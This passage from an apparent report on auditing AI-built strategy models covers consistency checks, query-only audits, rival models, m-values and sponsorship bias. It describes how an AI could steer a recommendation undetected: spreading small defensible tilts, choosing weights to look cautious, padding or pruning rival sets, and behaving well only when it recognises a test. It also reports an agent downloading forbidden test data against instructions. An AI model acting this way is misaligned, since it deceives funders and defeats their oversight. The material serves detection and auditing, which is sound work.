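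Fluri and colleagues applied it to GPT-4's forecasts. The probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 1, but in 10.9% of cases the sum was off by more than 0.2. On a harder check based on Bayes' rule, 58.8% of cases failed by a similar margin. They also asked the same question repeatedly and found that random variation explained less than a fifth of the large differences between forecasts for reworded versions of a question.

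Newer systems still fail such checks. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen language models for probabilities about stock returns. They measured incoherence using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that make money whatever happens. One model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the two combined. Someone who bet on each range separately and against the combination would be certain to profit. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the incoherence ten times as large.

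The equation "400 × 10" can't contradict itself, so the auditor has to compare it with what the same AI answers elsewhere. In separate sessions, she asks:

- how many deaths such a network would avert in years 1 to 5, in years 6 to 10 and in all ten years
- how likely such a network is to be fully working after five years, and after ten
- what share of its first-year effect such a network would still have in its tenth year.

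The first two parts of the first question should add up to the third, and the chance after ten years shouldn't be higher than after five. The last question is the most useful. An answer of 60% would contradict the AI's own model. An AI that writes a constant effect out of habit may well answer more accurately when someone asks it directly.

#### What a pass is worth

Failing a consistency check is strong evidence of a fault, but passing one does little to show that a forecaster is accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues designed.

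Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Across the fifteen models, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities, but some of their other checks had correlations near zero or negative. They attribute part of the relationship to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

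Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on real outcomes. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to reconcile conflicting forecasts. It removed every contradiction but raised the average error (Brier score) by 4%. Their own method, which trains a model to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast, removed most of the contradictions and reduced the error by 9%.

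Developers can also train AI systems to be coherent, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several methods. Even training for accuracy alone reduced consistency violations by 15% overall in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), although consistency between opposite questions got worse. As these methods spread, an auditor will find fewer contradictions, but an AI that leans the same way in every answer will still pass consistency tests.

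### An audit by queries alone

An AI can run many of these tests itself, without seeing the code. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well this works on models that predict whether stroke patients will die or become dependent on care. They trained eight models on data from a large trial and made three flawed copies of each. Each copy had one of three kinds of flaw:

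- **An underestimated group:** the model gives too low a risk to patients with a certain combination of features.
- **A reversed risk factor:** something that raises the risk, such as being unconscious, lowers it in the model.
- **An implausible step:** the risk jumps at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could enter any patient it liked but saw only the prediction, and nobody told it that some models contained planted flaws. It audited every model three times, typically in about 16 minutes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%) and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversal.

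The 96% result is less impressive than it looks. The three runs on each model always agreed, so there were only 24 independent tests. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script that Liu and Yang wrote for those three kinds found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models. Anyone using such an auditor should therefore have a program check each report against the model before reading it.

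A planted reversal is much easier to find than a coherent slant. Doctors already know that unconscious stroke patients are more likely to die, so a reversed effect contradicts knowledge from outside the model. There is no comparable knowledge of how quickly a new warning network loses its effect. Every term in a slanted model can also point in the right direction and have a defensible size.

The planted flaws also stood out from the rest of the model. The model assigns an underestimated group a lower risk than its other features imply, so the auditor can find the group by comparing similar patients. If a model underestimated everyone's risk by the same proportion, no group would stand out and queries alone would not reveal the error. The auditor would need to know how many patients actually died.

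Steering can also escape a check if it is split into small changes. Most of the planted flaws changed the log-odds, the scale on which these models add up risk factors, by about 1 or more. Lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. Someone who wanted the same total effect could spread it over ten terms, each shifted by 0.1. Liu and Yang counted a step or an underestimated group as a real problem only if it was at least 0.25, so they would have dismissed all ten.

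The network model's flaw is large but hard to spot, because the benefit rises smoothly with each extra year, always in the right direction, and nothing in the model contradicts it. An AI that could only query the model would soon work out that it multiplies the yearly effect by the duration. That would describe the equation perfectly, but the AI would still need to know something about real networks to see what was wrong with it.

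## Comparing rival model structures

A rival model is a model of the same decision with a different defensible structure. For example, someone who knows how warning networks age might have written a different equation. If the delivered model and a good rival recommend different options, the choice of structure decided the answer, whatever the inputs. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) describes structural uncertainty as the gap between a model and the real system. Because of that gap, a good outcome in the model doesn't guarantee a good one in the real system.

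### Where rivals come from

The most informative rival models come from independent builders. The auditor gives another modeller or a fresh AI session the funder's page, which lists the options, output measure and time span, and asks for a model built from scratch. She withholds the delivered model because a builder who has seen "400 × 10" will probably adjust the numbers and keep the multiplication.

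The auditor can also use published models as rivals, such as the Happier Lives Institute's alternative to GiveWell's deworming estimate. Published models usually come with stated reasons and outside criticism, but they were built to answer someone else's question, so the auditor has to convert them to the funder's output measure and time span before comparing them.

She can also vary the delivered model herself, one structural choice at a time. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* recommends adding parameters to a model to cover the possible structural choices. The fade *f* already does this for the network, since setting it to 0 gives the AI's model and setting it to 0.2 gives a rival. This method takes little work, but it covers only the choices that somebody has noticed.

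AI greatly reduces the work of varying a model's structure and assumptions. *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI*, an abstract by Rawlinson, Vinand and colleagues for a November 2026 conference, describes a pipeline that edits an existing health-economic model to create alternatives. A health economist first listed the structures, assumptions and settings to try, along with criteria for a plausible result, such as outside estimates of survival. The AI then programmed more than 100 versions of two published models, checked their results against the criteria and wrote a summary.

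Two health economists reviewed the work and judged it highly accurate, though the abstract gives no error rate and all the researchers work for one consultancy. A person chose what to vary, so the test provides little evidence about whether an AI can think of good rival models. The AI built every version by editing the originals, so any assumption that nobody listed would have remained in all of them.

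Adding more rival models doesn't always improve a comparison. If ten models all assume a constant effect, using all of them adds almost nothing to using one. The statistician David Draper advised modellers to "stake out the corners in the model space", meaning to pick reasonably well-supported models that lead to different predictions. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* describes a framework with a similar aim, in which analysts use several conceptual models, grade the pedigree of each, and then assess how well the set represents all the plausible models.

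### Reporting every version

The simplest way to use rival models is to show them all. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every combination of a set of defensible choices, or a large sample of the combinations, and reports the spread of results. The next table does this for three choices in the network model: how fast the effect fades, whether to count benefits for five years or ten, and whether to include running costs of $700,000 a year. Each figure is the network's cost per death averted. The stockpile's cost per death averted is $4,000 in every case.

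| | No fade | 10% fade | 20% fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, grant only | $2,500 | $3,840 | $5,600 |
| Ten years, with running costs | $4,250 | $6,530 | $9,520 |
| Five years, grant only | $5,000 | $6,100 | $7,440 |
| Five years, with running costs | $6,750 | $8,240 | $10,040 |

The network beats the stockpile in only two of the twelve versions. Both are in the top row, whose three versions are the only ones that use the time span and costs the funder had already settled on her page. Someone could therefore make a case for either option by deciding which choices to treat as still open.

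A table of hundreds of versions is unreadable, so analysts draw a specification curve instead. They plot the results from lowest to highest and mark underneath which choices produced each one. In this example, the two results below $4,000 would be at the left end, and the marks below them would show that both use ten years and grant dollars only.

*Accounting for methodological, structural, and parameter uncertainty in decision-analytic models* (Bilcke, Beutels and colleagues, 2011) provides a step-by-step guide and checklist for handling all three kinds of uncertainty in one model. The three are worth keeping separate when reporting a multiverse. How fast the network fades is a question of fact, so some answers can be more probable than others. But whether running costs count depends on what the funder wants to measure, so evidence can't give that choice a probability.

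### Averaging with weights

For factual questions, the auditor can combine rivals into a single estimate. She gives each model a weight equal to the probability that it is right and averages the results. If the constant-effect model has weight *w* and the model with a 20% fade has the rest, the expected number of deaths averted by the network is:

4,000 × *w* + 1,785 × (1 − *w*)

This equals the stockpile's 2,500 when *w* is about 32%, so the network stays ahead as long as the constant effect gets more than about a third of the weight.

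An AI could use this to look cautious while keeping its recommendation. It could give a 20% fade a weight of 65% and a constant effect a weight of 35%, and the average would still be 2,560 deaths averted. Few readers would suspect that a model with so much weight on the less favourable assumption was biased towards the network.

The choice of rival matters as much as the weight:

| Fade in the rival model | Deaths averted by the network in the rival | Weight the constant effect needs |
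|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 2,605 | None, since the network wins in both |
| 15% a year | 2,142 | 19% |
| 20% a year | 1,785 | 32% |
| 30% a year | 1,296 | 45% |

The threshold also depends on the fade's starting value. The auditor found that the figure of 400 deaths averted a year came from a two-year average. For a 20% annual fade to match that average, the network must avert about 444 deaths in its first year. That raises the ten-year total to 1,984 and lowers the threshold weight on the constant effect to 26%.

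For these reasons, the break-even weight is more useful to the funder than an average. She can ask people who run such networks whether there is at least a one-in-three chance that the effect holds steady for ten years, and nobody has to defend a precise weight.

The same two models can also be used to estimate the value of finding out which is right. If they are equally likely, the network is the better bet, but there is a 50% chance that choosing it would avert 715 fewer deaths than the alternative. A study that settled the question before the funder decided would therefore avert about 357 more deaths on average, which is worth $1.4 million at the stockpile's cost per death averted.

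#### Weights from data

Where data exist, statisticians can calculate the weights. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009) did this in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*. The model was human-built and compared open surgery with EVAR, a repair from inside the blood vessel, for 74-year-old men with a swollen abdominal artery.

Three choices made a large difference to the result: whether to include the patients' higher risk than other men of dying from heart and circulatory disease, whether to include an effect of EVAR on that risk, and whether to include an effect of EVAR on later deaths from the artery itself. Together, these choices gave the modellers eight possible structures.

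Jackson and colleagues weighted them with two standard measures, AIC and BIC. Both reward a model for making the observed data probable and penalise it for each extra parameter:

AIC = −2 log(*L*) + 2*p*

BIC = −2 log(*L*) + *p* log(*n*)

*L* is the highest probability (or probability density) that the model can give the data, *p* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of observations. A model's weight is exp(−AIC/2), or exp(−BIC/2), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the models. In the trial of about 1,000 patients, an extra parameter raises the penalty by 2 points under AIC and about 7 under BIC.

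The difference between 2 and 7 is enough to change the conclusion. The trial suggested that in the second year after surgery, EVAR patients died of heart and circulatory disease at three times the rate of the others, with a confidence interval from 1.12 to 8.36. AIC gives the version with this effect an 80% weight, and BIC gives it 26%. The next table shows the consequences for the whole model:

| | Chance that EVAR is worth £20,000 per QALY | Chance that it is worth £40,000 per QALY | Cost per QALY gained |
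|---|---|---|---|
| All three effects included | 1% | 8% | None gained on average |
| All three left out | 52% | 97% | £19,800 |
| Average of eight, AIC weights | 7% | 30% | £92,800 |
| Average of eight, BIC weights | 35% | 80% | £24,900 |

A health service willing to pay £40,000 per QALY would reject EVAR based on one average and accept it based on the other, even though both averages use the same data and the same eight models.

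Jackson and colleagues prefer AIC, arguing that it suits complex processes such as disease, where every model is an approximation, while BIC suits cases where one of the candidates is believed to be true. That is a good reason, but an analyst who looked at both averages first could find a good reason to choose either. The averages also assume that the three choices are independent. When Jackson and colleagues assumed that the two treatment effects always go together, the 7% rose to 11%.

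Automatic weights have a more serious problem when the records cover only a short period. Suppose the auditor uses AIC to compare a constant effect with a fade estimated from the other region's two years of records. Even if the effect really does fade by 20% a year, and the records show exactly the drop she would expect (about 88 deaths, with a standard error of 400), AIC gives the constant effect a weight of 73%. That is more than twice what the network needs. The constant effect gets this much weight because such a small and uncertain drop doesn't justify an extra parameter, so the formula would favour the network only because the other region's records are too short to show the fade clearly.

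Some choices can't be weighted from data. One example in the EVAR model is the death rate within 30 days of open surgery, which was 5% in the trial but 8% in routine hospital records. Deciding which figure applies to future patients takes judgement, and Jackson and colleagues recommend consulting experts rigorously. They also recommend reporting each model's result alongside the average, so that readers can see what affects the average.

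### Adding discrepancy terms

A different approach keeps a single model and estimates how wrong it might be. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, write the true result as the model's output plus an error:

*Z* = *f*(*X*) + δ

*Z* is the true value, *f*(*X*) is what the model would give if all its inputs were correct, and δ is the discrepancy, the part of the error that comes from the model's structure. Weights for rival models are hard to justify in health economics, because nobody observes the total costs and benefits of the options over a lifetime, and because it is hard to say how probable an abstract model is.

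Guessing δ for a whole model is hard too, so Strong and colleagues divide the model into its separate calculations. They ask whether each one would give the right answer if its inputs were right. If not, they add a discrepancy term to that calculation.

Strong and colleagues tested discrepancy terms on a simplified version of a model that NICE used to assess exercise on prescription. Without these terms, the model valued the programme at £247 per person after costs, with a 95% interval from −£315 to £1,002. They then added 48 terms, each centred on zero and typically about 5% of the quantity it corrected. The interval widened to between −£886 and £1,444, but the average stayed at £247.

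A sensitivity analysis of the 48 terms then showed that almost all the influential ones were in the calculation of how many people would end up with each disease. Strong and colleagues found that this calculation assumed the share of people who keep exercising stays constant over time. They replaced that assumption with a yearly decline in which about half of those exercising in one year continue to the next, and also let the health benefits build up over four years of exercise. With both changes, the average fell to £71.

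| | Average value per person | 95% interval | Chance that the programme is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% |
| With discrepancy terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% |
| Rebuilt with a decline | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% |

This human-built case closely resembles the network model. A term centred on zero treats errors in both directions as equally likely, so it can widen the range of results but can't correct a bias. If the auditor added such a term, with a standard deviation of 1,000, to the network's 4,000 deaths averted, the stockpile would avert more deaths in about 7% of cases, but the network would still avert more on average. A fade can only lower the network's total, so centring the term on zero already favours the network.

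Strong and colleagues note that an analyst who gives a term a non-zero average is in effect judging the model to be wrong. An auditor who believes that networks fade should make that judgement openly, and building the fade into the model is usually clearer than hiding it in an error term. The method is more useful for finding where to look. When Strong and colleagues halved or doubled the sizes of the terms in 81 combinations, the ranking of the terms barely changed, so it doesn't depend much on the 5%.

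### The m-value

If the auditor has hundreds of rivals, she can ask how unusual the delivered result is among them. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for this purpose. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if someone repeated one analysis on new data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and measures how extreme the result is among the analyses that someone could have run:

*m* = 2 × min{ Pr[*T* ≤ *t₀*], Pr[*T* ≥ *t₀*] }

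Here *t₀* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a stated set. The formula doubles the smaller tail probability, as a two-sided p-value does. If 1% of the analyses in the set give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.02. When reported results are random draws from the set, their m-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% should fall below 0.05.

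Miao and colleagues estimate the set with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. An AI writes personas for the question, one for each opposing belief and one neutral.
2. Several AI agents work under each persona, and the software logs every specification they try.
3. A program removes specifications without a usable estimate and standard error.
4. Other AI agents correct the remaining specifications and reject any with a major error.
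5. The researchers pool the survivors and work out how many have results at least as high, and at least as low, as the reported one.

In one application of this approach, sixty agents tested whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They produced about 6,000 specifications at a total cost of about $100. Of the 4,392 that survived, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. That interval was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one analysis would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

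Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 results from the 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% were below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws, and 1.8% were below 0.01. Among statistically significant human results, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the AI agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

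Honest human results would also land in the tails if the AI agents covered a narrower set of methods than people do. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. The agents were also instructed to vary their choices systematically in every round, so their specifications reflect what a thorough explorer would try more than what a careful analyst would report.

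#### Predicting the answer from the choices

Miao and colleagues also used the logs to test whether the choices behind an analysis predict its result. They trained a classifier to predict whether an estimate was positive from a description of the specification that left out the result. Its AUC was 0.92, which means it gives a randomly chosen positive specification a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one 92% of the time. The most useful predictors were the outcome variable, the countries included, the measure of immigration, the control variables and the statistical method.

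An analyst who knows these patterns can therefore make choices that favor a particular answer before running any model. An auditor could use the same patterns to check whether the choices in a report all favor the same answer.

Human analyses look much less predictable. Balaji and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues in which many teams tested the same immigration question. The differences the researchers could identify left 95.2% of the variation in results unexplained. Part of the contrast with the AI analyses is that the size of an estimate is harder to predict than its sign. Breznau's team also had to reconstruct the teams' choices afterward, while the AI agents recorded theirs.

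The 0.92 may also be too high. Each agent produced up to 100 specifications, many of them probably similar. Miao and colleagues don't report keeping each agent's specifications together when they split the data, so the classifier may have been tested on near-copies of analyses it was trained on.

#### The m-value of a strategy model

The m-value hasn't been tested on strategy models, and it could mislead for the network. Suppose the auditor collects 50 rivals that differ only in the fade, and ten of them assume a constant effect. All ten give 4,000 deaths averted, the highest total possible, so a fifth of the set is at least as high as the delivered result and the m-value is twice that, 0.4. The delivered result then doesn't look unusual, even if most of the other 40 rivals favour the stockpile. The funder needs to know how many good rivals fall on each side of 2,500, which the m-value doesn't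 measure.

The second problem is that a typical result can be wrong. Suppose the builders of 49 of the 50 rival models assume a constant effect out of habit, and the other builder includes a 20% fade because she has run such a network. Her model has an m-value of 0.04 and looks suspicious, while the other 49 look normal.

### Who decides what is defensible

Every method so far starts from a set of acceptable rivals, and someone has to decide what belongs in it. Miao and colleagues left that decision to an AI reviewer. Even human experts often disagreed about which analyses to pass, so a different reviewer could have produced different m-values.

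Someone who decides which models to include can pad the set with variants of the same model. Suppose the auditor has four rivals, with fades of 0%, 15%, 20% and 25%. With equal weights, the network averts 2,359 deaths on average and loses. If someone adds two more constant-effect models, one lasting 9 years and one lasting 11, the average rises to 2,906 and the network wins. Neither addition is absurd, but both repeat the constant-effect assumption already in the set.

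Padding the set of rivals with poor models can also make an extreme result look ordinary. If a delivered result is higher than all 50 rivals, its m-value is zero. Adding ten poor models with higher results would raise it to 0.33. As Balaji and colleagues report, the psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that most multiverse analyses never justify their alternatives, and that uncurated analyses can become analytic "black holes".

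An AI can exclude too many models just as easily. It could call the fade speculative because no study measures it for this network, and keep only models with published parameters. The remaining models would then all assume a constant effect.

The auditor can limit both kinds of manipulation with a few rules:

- **Set the entry conditions first.** She writes down what a rival must do, such as agree with the other region's first two years, before she sees which option it favours.
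- **Group the rivals by idea.** She divides the weight among the ideas first, and then among the versions of each. In the padded example, the three constant-effect models would share a quarter of the weight, and the average would return to 2,359.
- **Let others judge.** Balaji and colleagues describe a method from Heyman and colleagues, in which independent raters decide which alternatives are equivalent.
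- **Report what was left out.** A reader who disagrees with an exclusion can then put the rival back.

Grouping still requires judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as one idea. If the fades of 15%, 20% and 25% count as a single idea with half the weight, the average becomes 2,906 again and the network becomes the recommended option. The auditor should try more than one grouping and say so if the recommendation changes.

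### Rivals with different interests

Bank regulation provides a human example of comparing rival estimates. When several US banks lend jointly to one company, each may estimate the loan's risk separately. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the estimates that banks reported to regulators for the same loans. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A lower estimate reduces the capital a bank has to hold, so these banks had the most to gain from it.

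The evidence came from comparing many banks' estimates of the same loans and knowing who would benefit from a low one. A single bank's low estimate might have been an honest difference of opinion. An auditor can copy this design by asking several builders with different, known interests to model the same decision, then checking whether their results favor those interests. For the network, she might ask a company that sells sensors, a company that supplies medicine and a hospital that uses both.

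### Rivals that share a leaning

Comparing rival models only helps if they don't all make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across developers. The test questions had known answers, so the 60% figure doesn't translate directly to strategy models.

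In their separate immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex shared more analytical choices with each other than with human teams. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with Codex, the human results ranked in nearly the same order by m-value (a rank correlation of 0.93), and the two sets agreed on 93% of the results that fell below 0.05. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the m-value reflects the question and the data more than the AI system, but we would also expect this agreement if both systems shared the same habits.

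A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra rivals. If *n* rivals have equally large errors and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent rivals:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If rival models have a correlation of 0.5, twenty of them are equivalent to about 1.9 independent models, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. At a correlation of 0.2, twenty are equivalent to about 4.2. An auditor therefore gains more from one rival built in a truly different way than from another batch of AI runs.

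Using AI systems from different developers is an easy way to make the rival models more independent, but it may not be enough. It is better to include at least one human builder who has run a warning network or maintained its equipment, because that person knows things an AI may not use unless asked. Builders should work separately, without seeing the delivered model or one another's drafts. Before calculating any result, they should list the structural choices they considered.

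Rival models that use different kinds of evidence help too. The delivered model multiplies a yearly effect by a number of years. A rival could instead compare total deaths in regions that installed networks ten or more years ago with total deaths in similar regions that never did. It would have its own faults, such as other differences between the regions, but it wouldn't need to assume whether or how fast the effect fades, because the totals would already include any decline.

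The auditor can also test whether the AI systems building her models share a habit of assuming constant benefits. She picks several past projects whose benefits declined, preferably from unpublished records, and asks each system to model them from their starting conditions. If nearly all the systems assume constant benefits for those projects, she should count their constant-effect models of the network as a single rival.

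## What these audits catch and what they miss

No single test finds every kind of fault in a strategy model. The table rates how often a competent auditor with the full record would find each fault with each test. Nobody has measured these rates for strategy models, so the ratings are judgements based on how the tests work.

| Fault | Comparing code with write-up | Tracing numbers | Varying inputs | Testing structure | Building rivals |
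|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False number | Rarely | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Misused source | Rarely | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Silent decision | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Wrong functional form (the shape of an equation) | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |
| Slanted prior | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | Usually |
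| Missing consideration | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Many small leanings | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Leaning shared by all rivals | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |

Each fault in the first five rows has at least one test that usually finds it. If the AI had written 440 deaths averted a year where the study reports 400, tracing would find the error in minutes. A sensitivity analysis would miss it, because 440 is a plausible value.

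No test reliably finds a consideration the model leaves out. Suppose false alarms teach people to ignore the network's warnings, but the model has no line of code, number or input for this. The first three tests cannot detect the omission, so finding it depends on somebody thinking of the effect. An auditor might do so by asking what happens if the network issues a warning every day, and a rival builder might include the effect if she has seen it happen.

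A bias shared by all the rival builders is even harder to catch. If every builder overestimates how many people act on a warning, only outside evidence, such as records of how people responded to past warnings, could reveal the mistake.

### How small leanings add up

Suppose a longer model of the network multiplies ten quantities, such as the share of outbreaks that the sensors detect and the share of people who act on a warning. The AI sets each one 20% higher than a neutral modeller would and can defend every choice. The result is then about 6.2 times (1.2^10) what the neutral modeller would get.

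Whether an auditor would notice depends on how much honest modellers disagree. Suppose that for each quantity, a tilt of 20% is half a standard deviation of the defensible range, measured on a log scale so that multiplied quantities add up. Ten such tilts add up to five standard deviations. But honest differences also accumulate, although they partly cancel out. If the choices are independent, the standard deviation of their total is √10, or about 3.2 times that of a single choice. The AI's model is therefore this far from the centre of what honest modellers would produce:

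(10 × 0.5) / √10 = 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations

An honest model would be at least that far out in the same direction about 6% of the time. Its m-value among honest rivals would be about 0.11, which is unremarkable.

The leaning becomes much easier to see if the same AI has built several models of this kind:

| Models with ten choices each | Distance from the centre, in standard deviations | Chance that honest models are as far out |
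|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 5.0 | Less than one in a million |

For five models, the distance is 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5. The tilts all push the same way, while the honest differences still cancel out.

This calculation assumes that honest choices are independent, and even a slight correlation between them greatly reduces the distance. If every pair of the 50 choices has a correlation of 0.1, the distance for five models falls from 3.5 to 1.5, and adding more models could never raise it above 1.6. Such a correlation is quite likely when one AI builds all the models, because a harmless habit, such as always using the newest study, would recur in each of them.

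The auditor also has to know the centre of each defensible range. If she takes it from rival models that lean half as far in the same direction, she will measure only half the tilt, 1.8 instead of 3.5.

Finally, she has to say in advance which way the leaning should push each model. If she picks each model's direction after seeing the results, five honest models will together appear to lean by about 1.8 standard deviations on average.

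Detecting smaller leanings takes far more models. If the AI tilts each choice by a tenth of a standard deviation, the auditor needs 900 choices, or 90 models, to reach a distance of three. Each model would still be off by a factor of about 1.4, which is enough to change the result of a close comparison.

### Leanings in thousands of human-built models

Researchers have found this kind of leaning in human-built models by comparing thousands of them. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021. Companies that make drugs, medical devices or biotechnology had fully or partly funded 2,437 of them.

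Most of the analyses found the new treatment both more effective and more expensive than the alternative. Among these, the cost per QALY was 33% lower when industry had funded the analysis (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%), after adjustment for disease and study design. Across all the analyses, 78% of industry-funded results were below $50,000 per QALY, a common threshold for good value, compared with 65% of the others.

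A gap of 33% would be hard to find in any one model, because ten multiplied quantities could produce it if each moved by only about 4%.

Xie and Zhou found the gap in analyses that used a model, but found no significant difference between industry-funded and other results in analyses based on patient data from a trial. They point out that models need inputs from many sources and often project far into the future, and they cite earlier evidence that industry-funded studies tend to choose inputs that favour the sponsor's product.

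Ordinary quality ratings did not reveal the problem. The registry that supplied the data scores each analysis's methods and reporting from 0 to 7. The gap was significant among analyses that scored above 3, and industry-funded analyses were more likely than others to score above 5.

These results don't prove that sponsors steered their models. A company may prefer to pay for an analysis of a drug it already expects to do well, or it may leave bad results unpublished. Xie and Zhou also could not judge whether each analysis had compared the treatment with a sensible alternative.

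Researchers can rule out more of these explanations when they know what happened afterwards, as they do with bank loans. In 2007, Germany began to let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital to hold against each loan. As in the US, a lower predicted risk meant a bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve the models, and a bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years.

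*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 banks that chose this approach. The banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so for several years a bank could have loans under both the old and new rules. The banks predicted defaults for both groups of loans, but the predictions affected capital requirements only under the new rules.

| 2008 to 2012 | New rules | Old rules |
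|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks predicted fewer defaults for the loans under the new rules, yet more of those loans defaulted. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the risk.

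The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared predictions that different banks made for the same firm in the same year. Predictions under the new rules were 22% to 29% lower. The underestimation was worst where banks had the most to gain, such as at banks short of capital. Using actual default rates instead of the predictions would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by 76%, or €34.7 billion.

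The models under the new rules ranked borrowers by risk more accurately than the others but underestimated the overall risk. A test of ranking alone would therefore have made them look good. The bias was larger in loans that the banks issued after the reform, so they didn't simply lower their predictions for existing loans when the rules changed. Behn and colleagues think the banks made the most of the discretion the rules gave them, and do not allege fraud.

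Supervisors had examined these models before approving them. The researchers could see the pattern because they had data on 66,045 lending relationships in 2008 alone and on the defaults that followed.

### One-off decisions

A funder choosing between the network and the stockpile has no such data. A bank finds out within a year whether its prediction for a loan was right, but the funder has to wait ten years for the network's total. By then, newer AI systems will probably have replaced the one that built the model, and the funder will still not know what the rejected option would have achieved.

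Her other decisions may not help much either. If last year's model compared two school programmes and this year's compares two health projects, she may not know which option a leaning would favour in each.

However, AI makes a large sample possible. A funder can't ask a team of specialists to build a hundred models just to see which options they favor, but she can ask an AI system. For example, she could extend the swapped-label test to fifty short decisions. The AI would model each one twice, with its developer's product as the first option in one version and the second in the other.

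An auditor who compares the two versions of each decision doesn't need to know the centre of the defensible range. The comparison also cancels out habits unrelated to the developer, such as treating benefits as permanent, because they affect both versions equally. This makes it much stronger than pooling unrelated models.

This test covers only the leanings someone thought to look for. It would also miss a deliberate aim if the AI could tell test decisions from real ones and behaved well during the test.

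### Experiments on detecting faults

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors to test audits of an AI research system that saves every query, result and version of its code. They also built "audit agents", AI systems that search this record, answer questions about it and rerun analyses.

In one experiment, researchers collected 50 claims from the reports of each of three AI research systems and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for the altered claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full record and 0.268 with only the report.

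The auditors did worse with the other two systems' records, partly because these were harder to search. In one case, Queen and colleagues had removed a warning that the same data was used to choose and evaluate a model. All three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was still in the files, but it was scattered across separate experiments. An auditor looking for silent decisions in a strategy model could easily have the same difficulty.

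In a second experiment, eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25 planted errors on average, while the four who also had an audit agent and the full record found 3.5. The groups are too small for a precise comparison, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the agent from that of the record. Of the 33 problems that the second group reported, 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 may have been false alarms or real errors that nobody had planted.

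An audit agent also found a serious fault that nobody had planted. In an earlier run, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to predict, despite instructions not to. The researchers went back to a checkpoint from before the affected round, tightened the controls and repeated the work.

Queen and colleagues caution that their claims experiment measures how well auditors detect errors in a record, not scientific correctness. For example, an audit agent that checked the claim "the network averts 4,000 deaths" against the AI's record would find the calculation 400 × 10 and confirm the claim.

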